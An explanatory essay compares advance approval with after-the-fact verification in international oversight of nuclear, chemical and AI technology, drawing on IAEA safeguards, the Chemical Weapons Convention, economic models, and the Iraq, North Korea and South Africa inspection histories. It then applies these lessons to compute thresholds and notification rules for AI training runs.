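# Approval in advance and verification afterwards in the international oversight of dual-use technology

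## What it means to oversee a project before or after it begins

Dual-use technology serves civilian purposes but can also be used for weapons or cause other grave harm. The European Union's export rules define it slightly more narrowly, as items, including software, that have both civil and military uses, according to the summary on EUR-Lex, the Union's legal database. Uranium enrichment is the standard example. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% of the isotope uranium-235, and an enrichment plant raises that share. Uranium below 20% is low enriched, and most power reactors run on it. Uranium at 20% or above is highly enriched, and a weapon-maker can use it without enriching it further. The same kind of plant can make both.

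States have given international bodies part of the job of overseeing dual-use technologies, which these bodies can do in two ways. Verification afterwards (ex post verification) means checking existing facilities, materials or finished activities against what a state declared or what a rule permitted. Approval in advance (ex ante approval) means that a project may not begin until the oversight body has consented. Nuclear plants, chemical works and research on dangerous viruses have all raised the question of whether an international body should help shape future projects or only check existing ones. The training of large artificial intelligence (AI) models now raises it too.

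The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy and runs safeguards, a system of records, reports, measurements and inspections to detect whether a state has diverted nuclear material. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention and has 193 member states, according to the OPCW's *About Us* page.

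States can also inspect one another without an international inspectorate. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, analyses 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 arms control treaties concluded between 1959 and 2015. Two-party treaties used the parties' own inspectors 95% of the time. Treaties among many states used an institution's inspectors 47.4% of the time, so international inspectorates are common in such treaties but not the rule. The paper explains that two governments can arrange to visit each other, but hundreds of mutual inspections are hard to coordinate, and a neutral secretariat's findings are harder to dismiss as political.

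### The stages of a project

One example is an enrichment plant in a state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which puts all nuclear material in the state's peaceful activities under IAEA checks. The project starts with a decision to build, then moves through design, equipment purchases, construction and operation until the plant produces enriched uranium. An overseer can step in at any of these stages.

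Oversight can begin before a facility is designed. According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary, a state must send the Agency preliminary information as soon as it decides to build a facility or to authorise its construction. The state sends more detail during project definition, preliminary design, construction and commissioning. It provides this "design information" in a standard questionnaire, which covers the plant's layout, the quantity and flow of nuclear material, and the procedures for keeping account of that material. IAEA staff check whether the answers are enough to plan inspections. They also use them to choose where inspectors will measure material and to list the equipment that the plant cannot run without.

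Exporting states oversee the purchase stage. Two groups of these states, the Zangger Committee and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, publish "trigger lists" of nuclear equipment. If a company wants to sell a listed item to a state without nuclear weapons, the material that the item will process or produce must come under IAEA safeguards. The IAEA belongs to neither group. These controls apply to exports, so they do not cover a country that makes all the parts itself. The European Union's *Provisions for the Encouragement of Progress in the Field of Nuclear Energy*, part of the treaty that established the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom), cover both situations. A company must report a planned investment three months before it signs its first contracts with suppliers, or three months before work begins if it uses its own resources.

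During construction, inspectors can compare a nuclear plant with its plans. If the state had a duty to report the plant and did not, it is already in breach, and the IAEA treats the facility as undeclared even before any uranium has been brought in.

Once the plant operates, inspectors measure the material and compare the results with the operator's books. Seals and cameras cover the time between visits. Inspectors look for diversion, the removal of declared material for weapons or for unknown purposes. They also look for misuse of the plant, such as enriching uranium that the state never declared. Safeguards still apply to the product after it leaves the plant. They end, for example, when a reactor has consumed the material or it has become practically impossible to recover.

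An overseer may also have to return to an earlier stage. If the operator plans a modification that matters for safeguards, the state must send an updated questionnaire, and the IAEA examines the design again. A closed plant remains under safeguards until its essential equipment has been removed or made unusable. The inspections of existing plants for which the IAEA is best known depend on information that the state must provide before it builds.

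### Five degrees of involvement

Oversight also varies in what the overseer may do at each stage. There are roughly five degrees of involvement, each giving the overseer more influence over the project than the one before.

The lightest form of oversight is inspection afterwards, in which the project goes ahead and the overseer later checks the facility, the material or the records. Most of the IAEA's daily work is of this kind. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the number of verification activities at about 3,000 a year, across more than 1,300 facilities.

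Prior notification is a duty to tell the oversight body about a project before it begins, but not to get its consent. The Chemical Weapons Convention imposes this duty for the chemicals it controls most tightly, listed in its Schedule 1. A state must declare certain new facilities for these chemicals at least 180 days before operations begin (OPCW, 2020), and must give the same notice of planned changes to a declared facility. The notice gives the OPCW time to ask questions and prepare a visit, but does not by itself give it a right to stop the plant.

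In a design review without a veto, the overseer examines the plans and gives an opinion. Euratom works this way for nuclear investments. Under a regulation of the European Union (2000), the European Commission, the Union's executive, discusses the project with the company and records its views in a recommendation. The regulation only recommends that companies wait for the Commission's view before they go ahead. A company that ignored the advice might face political consequences, but it does not need the Commission's approval to proceed.

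Approval in advance, in the strict sense, requires that the overseer be able to veto a project. The IAEA's Statute gives it this power over projects for which a state asks its help in obtaining nuclear material or equipment. The Agency's Board of Governors must approve the project before the help arrives, and it considers, among other things, whether the plans, funds and staff are adequate. The power is limited because a state that can manage without the Agency's help does not need to ask for it.

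Oversight is heaviest when the overseer takes part in the project through joint design or ownership. A 1946 proposal would have had an international authority run the dangerous nuclear plants. The IAEA's Statute keeps a small part of that idea by allowing the Agency to acquire or establish its own facilities when those available to it are inadequate or offered on unsatisfactory terms. An overseer that owns a plant must also oversee itself, so the Statute makes the Agency's inspectors responsible for examining its own operations as well as those of states.

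### When the body acts, whether it can refuse, and whom it deals with

Arguments about early oversight often fail to separate three questions: when the overseeing body acts, whether it can refuse a project, and whether it deals with a state or directly with a company.

An international body can be involved early without having the power to refuse a project. The OPCW is told of a new Schedule 1 facility six months ahead, but the notification rule gives it no veto. A body that acts late can still have strong powers. If a state breaks the terms of an IAEA-assisted project and fails to correct the breach within a reasonable time, the Agency can suspend its assistance and withdraw the materials and equipment it supplied. Someone who wants an international body to "get involved earlier" may therefore be asking only for advance notice, or may be asking for a right to forbid projects, and the objections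 to the two are very different.

The third question, state or company, is easy to overlook because treaties bind states, while companies often do the building. For nuclear safeguards, the state must provide design information. Poirier, Whitlock and colleagues note in *Supporting Nuclear Growth Through Safeguards by Design* that designers and vendors have no such legal obligation. The IAEA tries to reach them through "safeguards by design", in which designers consider inspectors' needs while the drawings can still change. Whitlock (2024) describes this as a voluntary practice that starts the discussion earlier without adding requirements or changing the state's reporting duties. Starting early matters because a layout can affect inspections, and the operator's own work, for years. The IAEA adds in its Bulletin that early planning can leave room for inspection technology that does not yet exist.

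The European Union's *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016) requires "persons and undertakings" to report their investment projects directly to the Commission. The member state receives the report for information.

In the chemical case, companies report to their governments, which report to the OPCW. An American company that plans to make more than 100 grams a year of Schedule 1 chemicals for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes must declare the new facility to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department. BIS's *New Schedule 1 production facility* rule sets the deadline at 200 days before production starts. The US government's own deadline for declaring the facility to the OPCW is 180 days before production, so it has about 20 days to turn the company's declaration into a national one. The company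 does not have to report to the OPCW itself, so the OPCW depends on each government to collect the facts and pass them on.

### Training runs, FLOP and compute thresholds

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of internal numbers. Developers produce or substantially improve a model through a training run, a computation in which chips process data and repeatedly adjust those numbers to make the model perform better. The stages of the enrichment plant have rough equivalents in AI development. A company decides to train a model, settles its size and data, buys chips, builds a data centre and carries out the run, which produces the trained model. But a company that already owns a data centre, or rents one, can go from the decision to the run without buying or building anything, so an overseer who watches only purchases and construction sites would miss the run.

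The usual unit for the size of a training run is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. FLOP here measures the total work done, not the speed of the chips. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. The EU AI Act, the Union's main law on AI, sets one at 10²⁵ FLOP. A single chip performing 10¹⁵ operations a second would take about 317 years to reach that threshold, while 10,000 such chips running at full speed would take just under twelve days.

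Regulators measure computation largely because it is practical to do so. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, argues for checking computing power on physical grounds: frontier training needs a great deal of it, the data centres are hard to hide, and one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Data and algorithms, by contrast, are easy to copy. The Board also judges that current techniques do not let an outsider reliably verify the inner workings of a frontier model.

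A threshold of this kind is still only a proxy for what a model can do, since two models trained with the same amount of computation may differ considerably in their capabilities. The Board reports that the computation used for frontier training has doubled roughly every six months for a decade, so a fixed threshold covers more models over time. Under European law, the Commission can change the threshold, and it can use other criteria to designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk (roughly, the risk of large-scale harm to health, safety or society). A company whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model is an exception.

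Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that sarin, a nerve agent, has no civilian use, while one cluster of chips can train both medical models and cyberweapons, so an inspector has to judge whether a capability is dangerous and not merely whether a substance is present. The contrast is less sharp for chemicals in general, because companies make Schedule 1 chemicals for medicine and research, which is why the American 200-day rule exists. Still, an inspector can check the label and weight of a drum of chemicals, but has no equally simple way to tell what a training run is for.

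All five degrees of involvement have counterparts in AI, though most are so far only proposals at the international level. Inspection afterwards would mean checking a developer's claims about a finished run, such as how much computation it used or which safety tests the developer carried out. The Board describes a prior notification scheme in which developers would tell their government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and companies that rent out computing power would confirm that the notice exists before granting access. A developer who skipped the notice would get no chips, although nobody would have judged the project on its merits. Safeguards by design suggests how a review without a veto could work: outside experts would comment on the plan for a run while it can still change. The Board also mentions licensing developers; approving a particular training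 run would be a further step. The closest counterpart to joint ownership is neutral data centres, which rival states would build and guard together for their most sensitive computations.

The notification duty in the EU AI Act shows why the three questions need separate answers. Under Article 52, a company must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that its model will meet it. Developers have to reserve chips in advance, so they often know before the run ends. But the deadline does not depend on when the run starts, and the notice may arrive when training is well under way. The Commission deals with the company directly. It can reject the company's argument that a model is an exception, in which case the model falls under the stricter rules for systemic risk, but the article does not give the Commission power to refuse the training run.

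## When checking afterwards is enough and when it comes too late

A check that comes after a project has begun can still prevent harm if it comes soon enough. Suppose a state secretly takes nuclear material out of a declared plant. Inspectors need time to notice, and other governments then need time to do something effective about it. Meanwhile the state is working towards a finished weapon, after which the harm may be impossible to undo. Verification afterwards can prevent the harm only if:

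*time to detect + time to respond < time from the breach to irreversible harm*

Detection that meets this timing condition gives "timely warning". *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, a 1946 American government study on the control of atomic energy, required such warning from any system of safeguards. Danger signals had to come early enough for other nations, alone or together, to act. They also had to be unambiguous, since governments lose response time while they argue about what a signal means.

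Detection that comes too late can still deter. A state that expects to be caught and punished may decide not to break the rule at all, provided that:

*probability of detection × penalty > gain from the breach*

This version of the deterrence condition assumes that the state keeps its gain even when it is caught, because by then nobody can take it away. If the probability of detection is 20%, the penalty must be more than five times the gain to deter the state, while at 90% it only has to be slightly larger than the gain. The IAEA's 2001 safeguards glossary gives these percentages as the "low" and "high" levels at which inspectors plan their checks of nuclear accounts. Nobody has comparable figures for the penalty or the gain, and the IAEA's current glossary, from 2022, calls deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable".

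Late detection can also reduce the penalty, because other governments can threaten a state that has a half-built bomb more easily than one that has a finished bomb. Baker (2023) points out in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that when verification is weak, a state may break the rules because it fears that its rivals will do so first.

### Significant quantities and timeliness goals

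The aims of the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement are timely detection and deterrence "by the risk of early detection". To plan inspections, the Agency had to express these aims as amounts of material and lengths of time.

A "significant quantity" is the approximate amount of nuclear material from which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be excluded, allowing for losses in manufacturing. For plutonium, a weapon material that forms in reactor fuel, the amount is 8 kg. For uranium, it is the amount that contains 25 kg of uranium-235 if the uranium is highly enriched, or 75 kg if it is low enriched. "Conversion time" is the time a state would need to turn the material into finished metal parts for a weapon. The table compares the conversion times in the current glossary with the timeliness goals in the 2001 edition, which are target times for detecting the sudden removal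 of a significant quantity.

| Material at the start | Conversion time | Timeliness goal (2001) |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials in unused compounds or mixtures | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in fuel that has been in a reactor | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low enriched or natural uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

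In every row the goal is at least as long as the longest conversion time. If a state removed the material the day after an inspection and the IAEA detected the loss exactly on schedule, the metal parts could already be finished. The timing condition would then fail even if other governments needed no time to respond.

Cochran (2005) makes this criticism of the one-month goal in a draft conference paper, *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. He considers the estimate of 7–10 days realistic because, by his reckoning, Los Alamos made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. But even detection within ten days would leave too little time for diplomatic pressure, because IAEA staff would have to report to the Board of Governors, and the Board to the UN Security Council, before anyone acted. According to Cochran, the IAEA also inspected less often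 than its goals required, because it lacked resources and member states resisted.

The conversion times are deliberately pessimistic. They assume that the state already has every facility it needs, has tested the process with substitute materials, and has built and tested all the non-nuclear parts of the weapon. They also leave out the time needed to transport the material and assemble the weapon. The 2001 glossary allowed longer detection times in states where the IAEA had concluded that there were no undeclared nuclear activities. Since 2014 the IAEA has planned inspections for each state based on the routes by which it could acquire weapon material. The goals in the table are therefore a benchmark, and actual inspection schedules vary between states.

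Frequent inspection does not help if the loss is too small to measure. Reprocessing plants, which separate plutonium from used reactor fuel, are the hardest case. Cochran puts the gap between the recorded and measured stock at 0.5–1% of the material that passes through such a plant. For a pilot plant that processes 80 tonnes of fuel a year, containing about 800 kg of plutonium (about 1%), the gap is 4–8 kg a year, or up to one significant quantity. He estimates that a state with a large commercial plant could divert the same amount within about a month without detection.

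The time available to inspectors also depends on what a state has already built legally. A state with a stock of highly enriched uranium metal could make weapon parts within days, while one with only low enriched uranium would need months. In an analysis that Cochran quotes, Marvin Miller explains that a centrifuge enrichment plant reaches full production within hours of a change in what it makes, while a plant using the older gaseous diffusion process takes months. A body that influences which plants a state builds, or what stocks it keeps, can give its inspectors more time later, which is a reason to involve it early even if inspection remains its main tool.

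### Economic models of early and late control

Economists have studied a similar choice that governments face within countries, between regulating a dangerous activity before any harm occurs and making those responsible pay afterwards. Paying afterwards, known as liability, can prevent harm only through deterrence, because the harm has already happened by the time a court orders payment.

In Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, a party can spend an amount x on care, which lowers the probability p(x) of an accident that would do harm h. The best level of care for society minimises x + p(x)h, the cost of care plus the expected harm. A party that faces only liability minimises a different sum:

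*x + p(x) × probability of being sued × the smaller of h and the party's assets*

If a party owns 200, could cause harm of 1,000 and would face a one-in-two chance of being sued for it, it acts as if the harm were only 100 and so takes too little care. Lawyers call a party that cannot pay in full "judgment proof". Shavell (1986) notes in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that firms as well as individuals can be in this position.

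Regulation avoids this weakness because a party must meet a safety standard before it may start. But the regulator in Shavell's model does not know how much harm each party could do, so it sets one standard suited to the average. Safer parties then spend too much on care and more dangerous ones too little. Regulation is better than liability when lawsuits are unlikely, the parties' assets are small, or the parties are very similar. In the middle range, using both is best, with a lower standard than regulation alone would need. But if lawsuits are very unlikely or assets very small, liability adds nothing to regulation.

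Liability can fail even when every injurer is sued and can pay. In *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, a 1987 working paper that became a journal article in 1990, Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen study firms that do not know how much care a court will later demand. Such firms may take too much care or too little. With a new technology, such as genetic engineering at the time, the uncertainty may be so wide that a little extra care hardly changes a firm's chance of being found liable. In their equations, the firm then takes too little care. A minimum standard set in advance can correct this, and it too should be lower than if it were the only rule. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a comment with the same title, call the claim about too little care a conjecture and complete the argument by adding one mild assumption.

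Neither model covers an overseer that discovers a problem and stops the project. *Ex ante or ex post competition policy?* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2011) covers this case for company mergers. An authority can block a merger in advance, when it knows little, or let it proceed and reverse it later, when it knows more. The disadvantages of waiting are the harm done in the meantime and the cost of reversing the merger.

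Suppose a project is equally likely to bring a benefit of 10 a year or a harm of 12 a year for five years, and everyone learns which after the first year. On average it loses 1 a year, so an authority that could decide only once should refuse it. If the authority can stop the project after a year, the good outcome brings a benefit of 50 and the bad one brings a harm of 12 plus the cost of stopping. Allowing the project is then worthwhile as long as stopping it costs less than 38. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2023), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, prove that, in general, an authority should block a project in advance only if its expected effect is negative and undoing it would cost more than a certain threshold. The threshold rises when the possible effects are more widely spread around the same average, because there is then more to learn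 from waiting.

Later control can discourage firms from starting useful projects that the authority might reverse, but it can also lead firms to behave better in the hope of keeping their approval. A firm may also deliberately make reversal more expensive. Ottaviani and Wickelgren suggest that Facebook's integration of its platform with WhatsApp, which it bought in 2014, made a break-up more expensive. The case also illustrates how hard it is to judge a project in advance. When the European Commission approved the purchase, it expected technical integration to be difficult, and it later fined Facebook for giving it inaccurate information.

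These models describe private parties under a government that can enforce its decisions, and several of their assumptions do not hold between states. In Shavell's model, a party cannot start without meeting the standard. But an international rule binds only the states that accept it, and even they can build in secret. Regulation between states therefore loses much of the advantage over liability that it has within a country.

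Payment after the harm is an even weaker remedy between states. No state could compensate others for a nuclear attack on a large city, and a state with nuclear weapons may be able to resist any court or sanction. The authority that Ottaviani and Wickelgren describe can order a firm to undo a merger, but international inspectors usually have to rely on governments to apply pressure, and those governments may disagree or have interests of their own. Inspectors also cannot make engineers forget what they have learned. The harder a project is to undo, the stronger the case for examining it before it begins, and this applies between states too because it does not depend on courts.

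### A worked comparison

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose states plan 100 projects, 2 of which are dangerous. Each dangerous project will cause 1,000 units of harm unless somebody stops it. Without oversight, the expected harm is 2,000 units.

In the first scheme, a body reviews every project in advance. It stops 80% of the dangerous projects and wrongly refuses 5% of the harmless ones. The delay from each review counts as a loss of 1, and each wrongful refusal counts as a loss of 10.

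| Cost of review in advance | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | 100 × 1 | 100 |
| Harm from dangerous projects that pass | 2 × 20% × 1,000 | 400 |
| Harmless projects refused | 98 × 5% × 10 | 49 |
| Total | | 549 |

In the second scheme, all projects go ahead and inspectors check them afterwards, which costs 20 in all. If inspection prevents a share q of the harms, the total cost is 2,000(1 − q) + 20. The two schemes cost the same when q is about 74%, and inspection is cheaper than review when q is higher.

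The share q depends on the timing and deterrence conditions. It includes the projects that inspectors catch in time and those that states abandon for fear of being caught. If inspectors always arrive too late and nobody fears the penalty, q is zero and inspection costs 20 without preventing anything.

The answer depends heavily on the size of the harm. If each harm costs 100 instead of 1,000, review costs 189, and inspection is cheaper once it prevents about 16% of the harms. If each harm costs 10,000, inspection has to prevent about 79%. As the harm grows further, this threshold approaches 80%, the share that review stops. When the possible harm is very large, the costs of delay and wrong refusals hardly matter, and the better method is the one that stops more of the dangerous projects.

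The body could also use both methods. If inspectors are as likely to stop a dangerous project that has passed review as any other, the total becomes 569 − 400q. With q at 50%, that is 369, compared with 549 for review alone and 1,020 for inspection alone. Adding inspection to review lowers the total once q exceeds 5%, and adding review to inspection lowers it unless inspection already prevents about 91% of the harms. The benefit of combining them may be smaller than this, because a project disguised well enough to pass review may also deceive inspectors.

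### Projects that nobody submits for approval

The calculation assumes that every project is submitted for review, but the people behind a dangerous project have the strongest reason to hide it. If one of the two dangerous projects stays secret, the cost of relying on review alone rises from 549 to 1,348. If both stay secret, it rises to 2,147, which is more than the cost of having no oversight. The reviewers would then delay the 98 harmless projects and refuse about five of them, while both dangerous projects went ahead.

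Approval in advance therefore has no force without verification. Inspectors have to confirm that approved projects follow their plans, and somebody has to look for projects that nobody submitted. Inspecting only declared sites misses undeclared work, just as advance review misses projects that states don't submit. Baker finds that the nuclear safeguards system, which was designed to focus on declared facilities, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones, most seriously in Iraq, although the weapon programmes concerned were all discovered or abandoned before they produced a weapon.

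An approval rule can make verification more timely. Under such a rule, as under the duty to report new nuclear plants, a state is in breach as soon as it builds without complying, not only when it diverts uranium or enriches it for a weapon. Inspectors who find the site do not have to prove what the plant is for, and other governments may have months or years to respond before it produces anything. They would gain much less time with an AI training run, which can be over within weeks.

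## How verification afterwards works and what it has caught or missed

Most of the evidence on verification afterwards comes from the nuclear field. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, allows five members to keep nuclear weapons, and the others promise never to make them. Each of the others must also conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA, based on a model that the Agency's Board of Governors approved in 1971.

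### One inspection cycle

The verification cycle begins when a state's safeguards agreement takes effect and the state sends the IAEA an initial report declaring all its nuclear material under safeguards. An IAEA guide for governments describes such declarations as the basis of verification.

From then on, plant operators keep records of the material they hold, and the state uses those records to report to the IAEA. The IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* describes the main documents. An inventory change report records material that arrives or leaves, a physical inventory listing shows what the operator found at a stocktaking, and a material balance report combines the two for the period.

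To verify the accounting records, inspectors count and weigh containers, take samples for laboratory analysis, and check that nobody has broken the seals or tampered with the cameras. In 2025 the IAEA collected nearly 1,000 samples, kept nearly 1,400 cameras in place and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua.

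The comparison comes down to one sum:

*material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock*

Suppose a plant starts the year with 120 kg of plutonium, receives 300 kg and ships 290 kg. It should have 130 kg left. If inspectors find 127 kg, 3 kg is unaccounted for. No measurement is perfect, so the gap is rarely exactly zero. If measurement errors over the year typically add up to 2 kg, a gap of 3 kg is unremarkable. But if they typically add up to 0.5 kg, the gap is six times the usual error, and the operator has to explain it. The explanation may be innocent, such as a clerical mistake or material stuck in the pipes.

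If the IAEA still can't account for what it has found, its Director General can request a special inspection of places or information outside the normal routine. The Board can require the state to accept the inspection without delay if it judges this "essential and urgent". If the state refuses, the Board can report the state to the UN Security Council. The IAEA does not have to prove that the state wanted a bomb, because the model agreement also covers diversion "for purposes unknown".

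*Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010), a history funded by the US Department of Energy, reports no significant diversion of nuclear material under an NPT safeguards agreement. That record can't include undetected losses, but it suggests that the accounting works for material that states declare.

The system was much weaker at finding material that states had left out of their declarations. A declaration can be correct about everything it lists and still be incomplete. The 1971 model agreement gave the IAEA the right and duty to safeguard all the nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, but it normally let inspectors visit only agreed "strategic points" inside declared facilities. Special inspections could go further, but diplomats came to see them as confrontational, and a Director General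 needed a compelling case before asking for one.

### Routine and challenge inspections of chemical plants

Chemical inspections also start from declarations. OPCW inspectors visit a declared plant and check that it matches its description. The American Chemical Society describes these routine visits as cooperative and reports that the OPCW carried out more than 5,500 inspections in over 80 countries between April 1997 and June 2014. These included visits to over 2,000 of the more than 5,000 industrial sites that governments had declared, so roughly three in five of those sites had not been inspected after 17 years.

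Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member state that suspects another of cheating can demand that the OPCW inspect a site there, in what is called a challenge inspection. The inspected state must give inspectors enough access to establish the relevant facts, but it may protect sensitive information. The drafters expected routine inspections to check what states declared and challenge inspections to deter them from leaving things out.

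By 2021, 24 years after the Convention took effect, no state had requested a challenge inspection. In the Convention's first five years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of breaking it but never asked for an inspection. Iran denied the accusations. The OPCW has practised challenge inspections, for example in a trial in the United States in 2001.

In a more recent example, a coalition led by the United States launched air strikes against Syrian sites on 14 April 2018, in response to a chemical attack in the town of Douma a week earlier. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) argues that the coalition should have requested a challenge inspection instead, and questions the choice of one target. Andersson Sundén and colleagues suggest that states tend not to make formal challenges when a great power protects the suspected violator.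 The right to request an inspection, which depends on one government publicly accusing another, may therefore be least useful in the most serious cases.

### North Korea: a declaration that the samples contradicted

North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect on 10 April 1992, when the country already had several nuclear facilities. Its initial declaration included a small reactor at Yongbyon and a "radiochemical laboratory", which was a large reprocessing plant. North Korea said it had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium there, in a single operation, from a few dozen damaged fuel elements.

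Inspectors began checking this account in mid-1992. They analysed samples of the plutonium and took wipe samples from inside the sealed boxes where workers had handled it. Such samples can help date reprocessing, because it removes americium, which then builds up again at a known rate as one isotope of plutonium decays. According to Rosenthal and colleagues, the results pointed to several reprocessing operations rather than one. The United States suspected that North Korea had unloaded as much as a full reactor core in 1989. It gave the IAEA satellite images of two undeclared structures near the plant that appeared to be disguised stores for radioactive waste.

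Analysing the waste would have helped show how much plutonium North Korea had made, but the government called the sites military and refused access. In 1993 Hans Blix, then Director General of the IAEA, formally requested a special inspection. The IAEA had carried out only one before, in Romania, where a new government had asked for it to clarify what its predecessor had done. North Korea refused again, and the Board, which had been "stunned to silence" by the American images, gave it three months to comply. North Korea rejected this too and threatened to leave the NPT. The Board then found North Korea in breach of its agreement and reported it to the Security Council.

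The Council could not make North Korea comply. Talks with the United States led to the Agreed Framework, which froze the Yongbyon facilities under IAEA supervision, but North Korea later left the NPT and developed nuclear weapons. In terms of the timing condition, detection was quick, since inspectors found the contradiction soon after they arrived, but other governments had no effective response ready. It also helped the inspectors that the suspicious sites were at or next to the declared ones.

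### Iraq: a weapons programme beside inspected buildings

Iraq had a comprehensive safeguards agreement and regular inspections, but the IAEA did not discover the country's nuclear weapons programme until after the 1991 Gulf War. The Security Council then gave inspectors far wider powers in Iraq than any safeguards agreement did.

Iraq had declared two research reactors and a fuel laboratory at its Tuwaitha research centre. Post-war inspectors found that it had used other buildings at the site for secret work. Iraqi scientists had separated plutonium from uranium they had irradiated without reporting it, and had built and run equipment for electromagnetic isotope separation, which enriches uranium by using magnets to sort atoms by mass. Before the war, inspectors had worked in neighbouring buildings but had no routine right to enter these.

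The larger plants were elsewhere. Iraq had two electromagnetic enrichment plants, at Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat, a centrifuge plant at Al Furat, and a site for developing and making the weapon itself. It also produced more than 100 tons of uranium ore concentrate to supply the programme. Iraq properly declared the concentrate it imported from Niger and Portugal, but its safeguards agreement did not require it to report domestic production, because full safeguards applied only once uranium was pure enough to be made into fuel or enriched.

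Iraq also had no legal duty to declare much of its secret work. It did not have to report workshops that made parts for centrifuges and magnets, since they handled no nuclear material. The countries that sold it specialised equipment did not have to tell the IAEA. Iraq did not have to declare even a finished enrichment plant until 180 days before nuclear material entered it, and Ash Sharqat and Al Furat had not reached that point when the war began.

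In the year before the war, some governments were tracking and intercepting purchases for the centrifuge programme, and at least one suspected Tarmiya. None gave the IAEA evidence that pointed to a particular site. Rosenthal and colleagues doubt that a tip about Tarmiya would have been enough for a special inspection, because that would have required much stronger evidence. When inspectors went there after the war, they had been briefed to look for centrifuges, which was the wrong technology.

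Baker concludes that Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons in spite of inspections. The inspections did not detect the programme in time. Inspectors gained the access that exposed it only because a coalition had defeated Iraq in a war over its invasion of Kuwait.

### South Africa: an account completed after the weapons were gone

South Africa joined the NPT in July 1991 and concluded its safeguards agreement that September. It had run uranium enrichment plants outside safeguards for years, and many governments assumed it had worked on nuclear weapons. The IAEA's member states asked the Agency to verify that South Africa's list of nuclear material was complete, a much harder task than checking that nothing on the list had gone missing.

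South Africa did not mention weapons in its initial declaration, and arguably had no duty to once it no longer had any. Inspectors nevertheless found two strong signs of a weapons programme. One was a shaft for nuclear tests in the Kalahari Desert, hidden under a concrete pad where people were servicing vehicles. The other was an abandoned facility for experiments with nuclear chain reactions, just outside the fence of the Pelindaba nuclear centre. There were also discrepancies in the inventory. Pressure to explain these findings contributed to the government's decision in 1993 to disclose that it had built and dismantled six nuclear weapons.

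South Africa then invited the IAEA to check its account. The Agency added weapons experts to its team, visited any site it considered relevant and interviewed former managers and workers. It found no indication that the declared inventory was incomplete. According to Rosenthal and colleagues, this finding gave reasonable assurance, but it did not prove that no material was missing.

The case is the best evidence that inspectors can reconstruct a secret programme years later, but it was unusually favourable because the government had already given up its weapons and wanted others to believe that it had. Inspectors faced a similar task in North Korea at about the same time, but the government refused them access to two buildings, and the IAEA could not finish its work.

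### What the Additional Protocol changed

Fischer, a former IAEA official, observes in *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* that governments with advanced nuclear industries kept the Agency at a distance when things went well and gave it a larger role after something went wrong. He counts Iraq and North Korea as the first two countries found to have violated their NPT safeguards agreements.

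The Board first strengthened the system within its existing powers. In February 1992 it reaffirmed the right to special inspections, though it expected them only on "rare occasions", and that year it also required earlier notice of new facilities. In 1995 it accepted environmental sampling, in which inspectors wipe surfaces for traces of nuclear material, wherever they already had access. Other changes needed each state's consent, so in May 1997 the Board approved a model for a second agreement, the Additional Protocol.

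The table compares several of the gaps that Iraq had exploited with the remedies in the Protocol.

| What Iraq kept from inspectors | Rule under the 1971 model | Change under the Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratories beside inspected buildings | Routine access only to agreed points in declared facilities | Access to every building on the site of a declared facility |
| Ore concentrate produced at home | No reports on production at this early stage | Information and access from mines to waste sites |
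| Workshops for enrichment equipment | No reports on work without nuclear material | Declarations of research and of specified manufacturing |
| Purchases of specialised equipment abroad | Reports only on trade in nuclear material | Exporting states report sales of listed equipment |

The Protocol also makes suspicions easier to follow up. Inspectors can seek access elsewhere in the country when they have a question about a declaration or find an inconsistency in it, without the public confrontation of a special inspection. They can take environmental samples at places other than nuclear facilities.

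Negotiators left some gaps in the reporting requirements. The United States wanted states to report dual-use equipment, which has both nuclear and non-nuclear uses, but the first full draft in 1996 did not include this. The IAEA had proposed to receive and verify reports of both imports and exports, but the final text requires reports of exports only, and nobody checks them systematically. Countries with large nuclear industries worried about cost and intrusion, while many developing countries feared that more spending on safeguards would reduce the technical help they received from the IAEA. Rosenthal and colleagues cite an account by the researcher Oliver Meier in which Germany changed its position only after President Clinton telephoned Chancellor Kohl.

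Baker finds no known major failure of nuclear safeguards where the Additional Protocol applies. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because few states are known to have attempted a serious violation, a state that plans one can decline to sign the protocol, and a programme that is still secret would not be counted among known failures.

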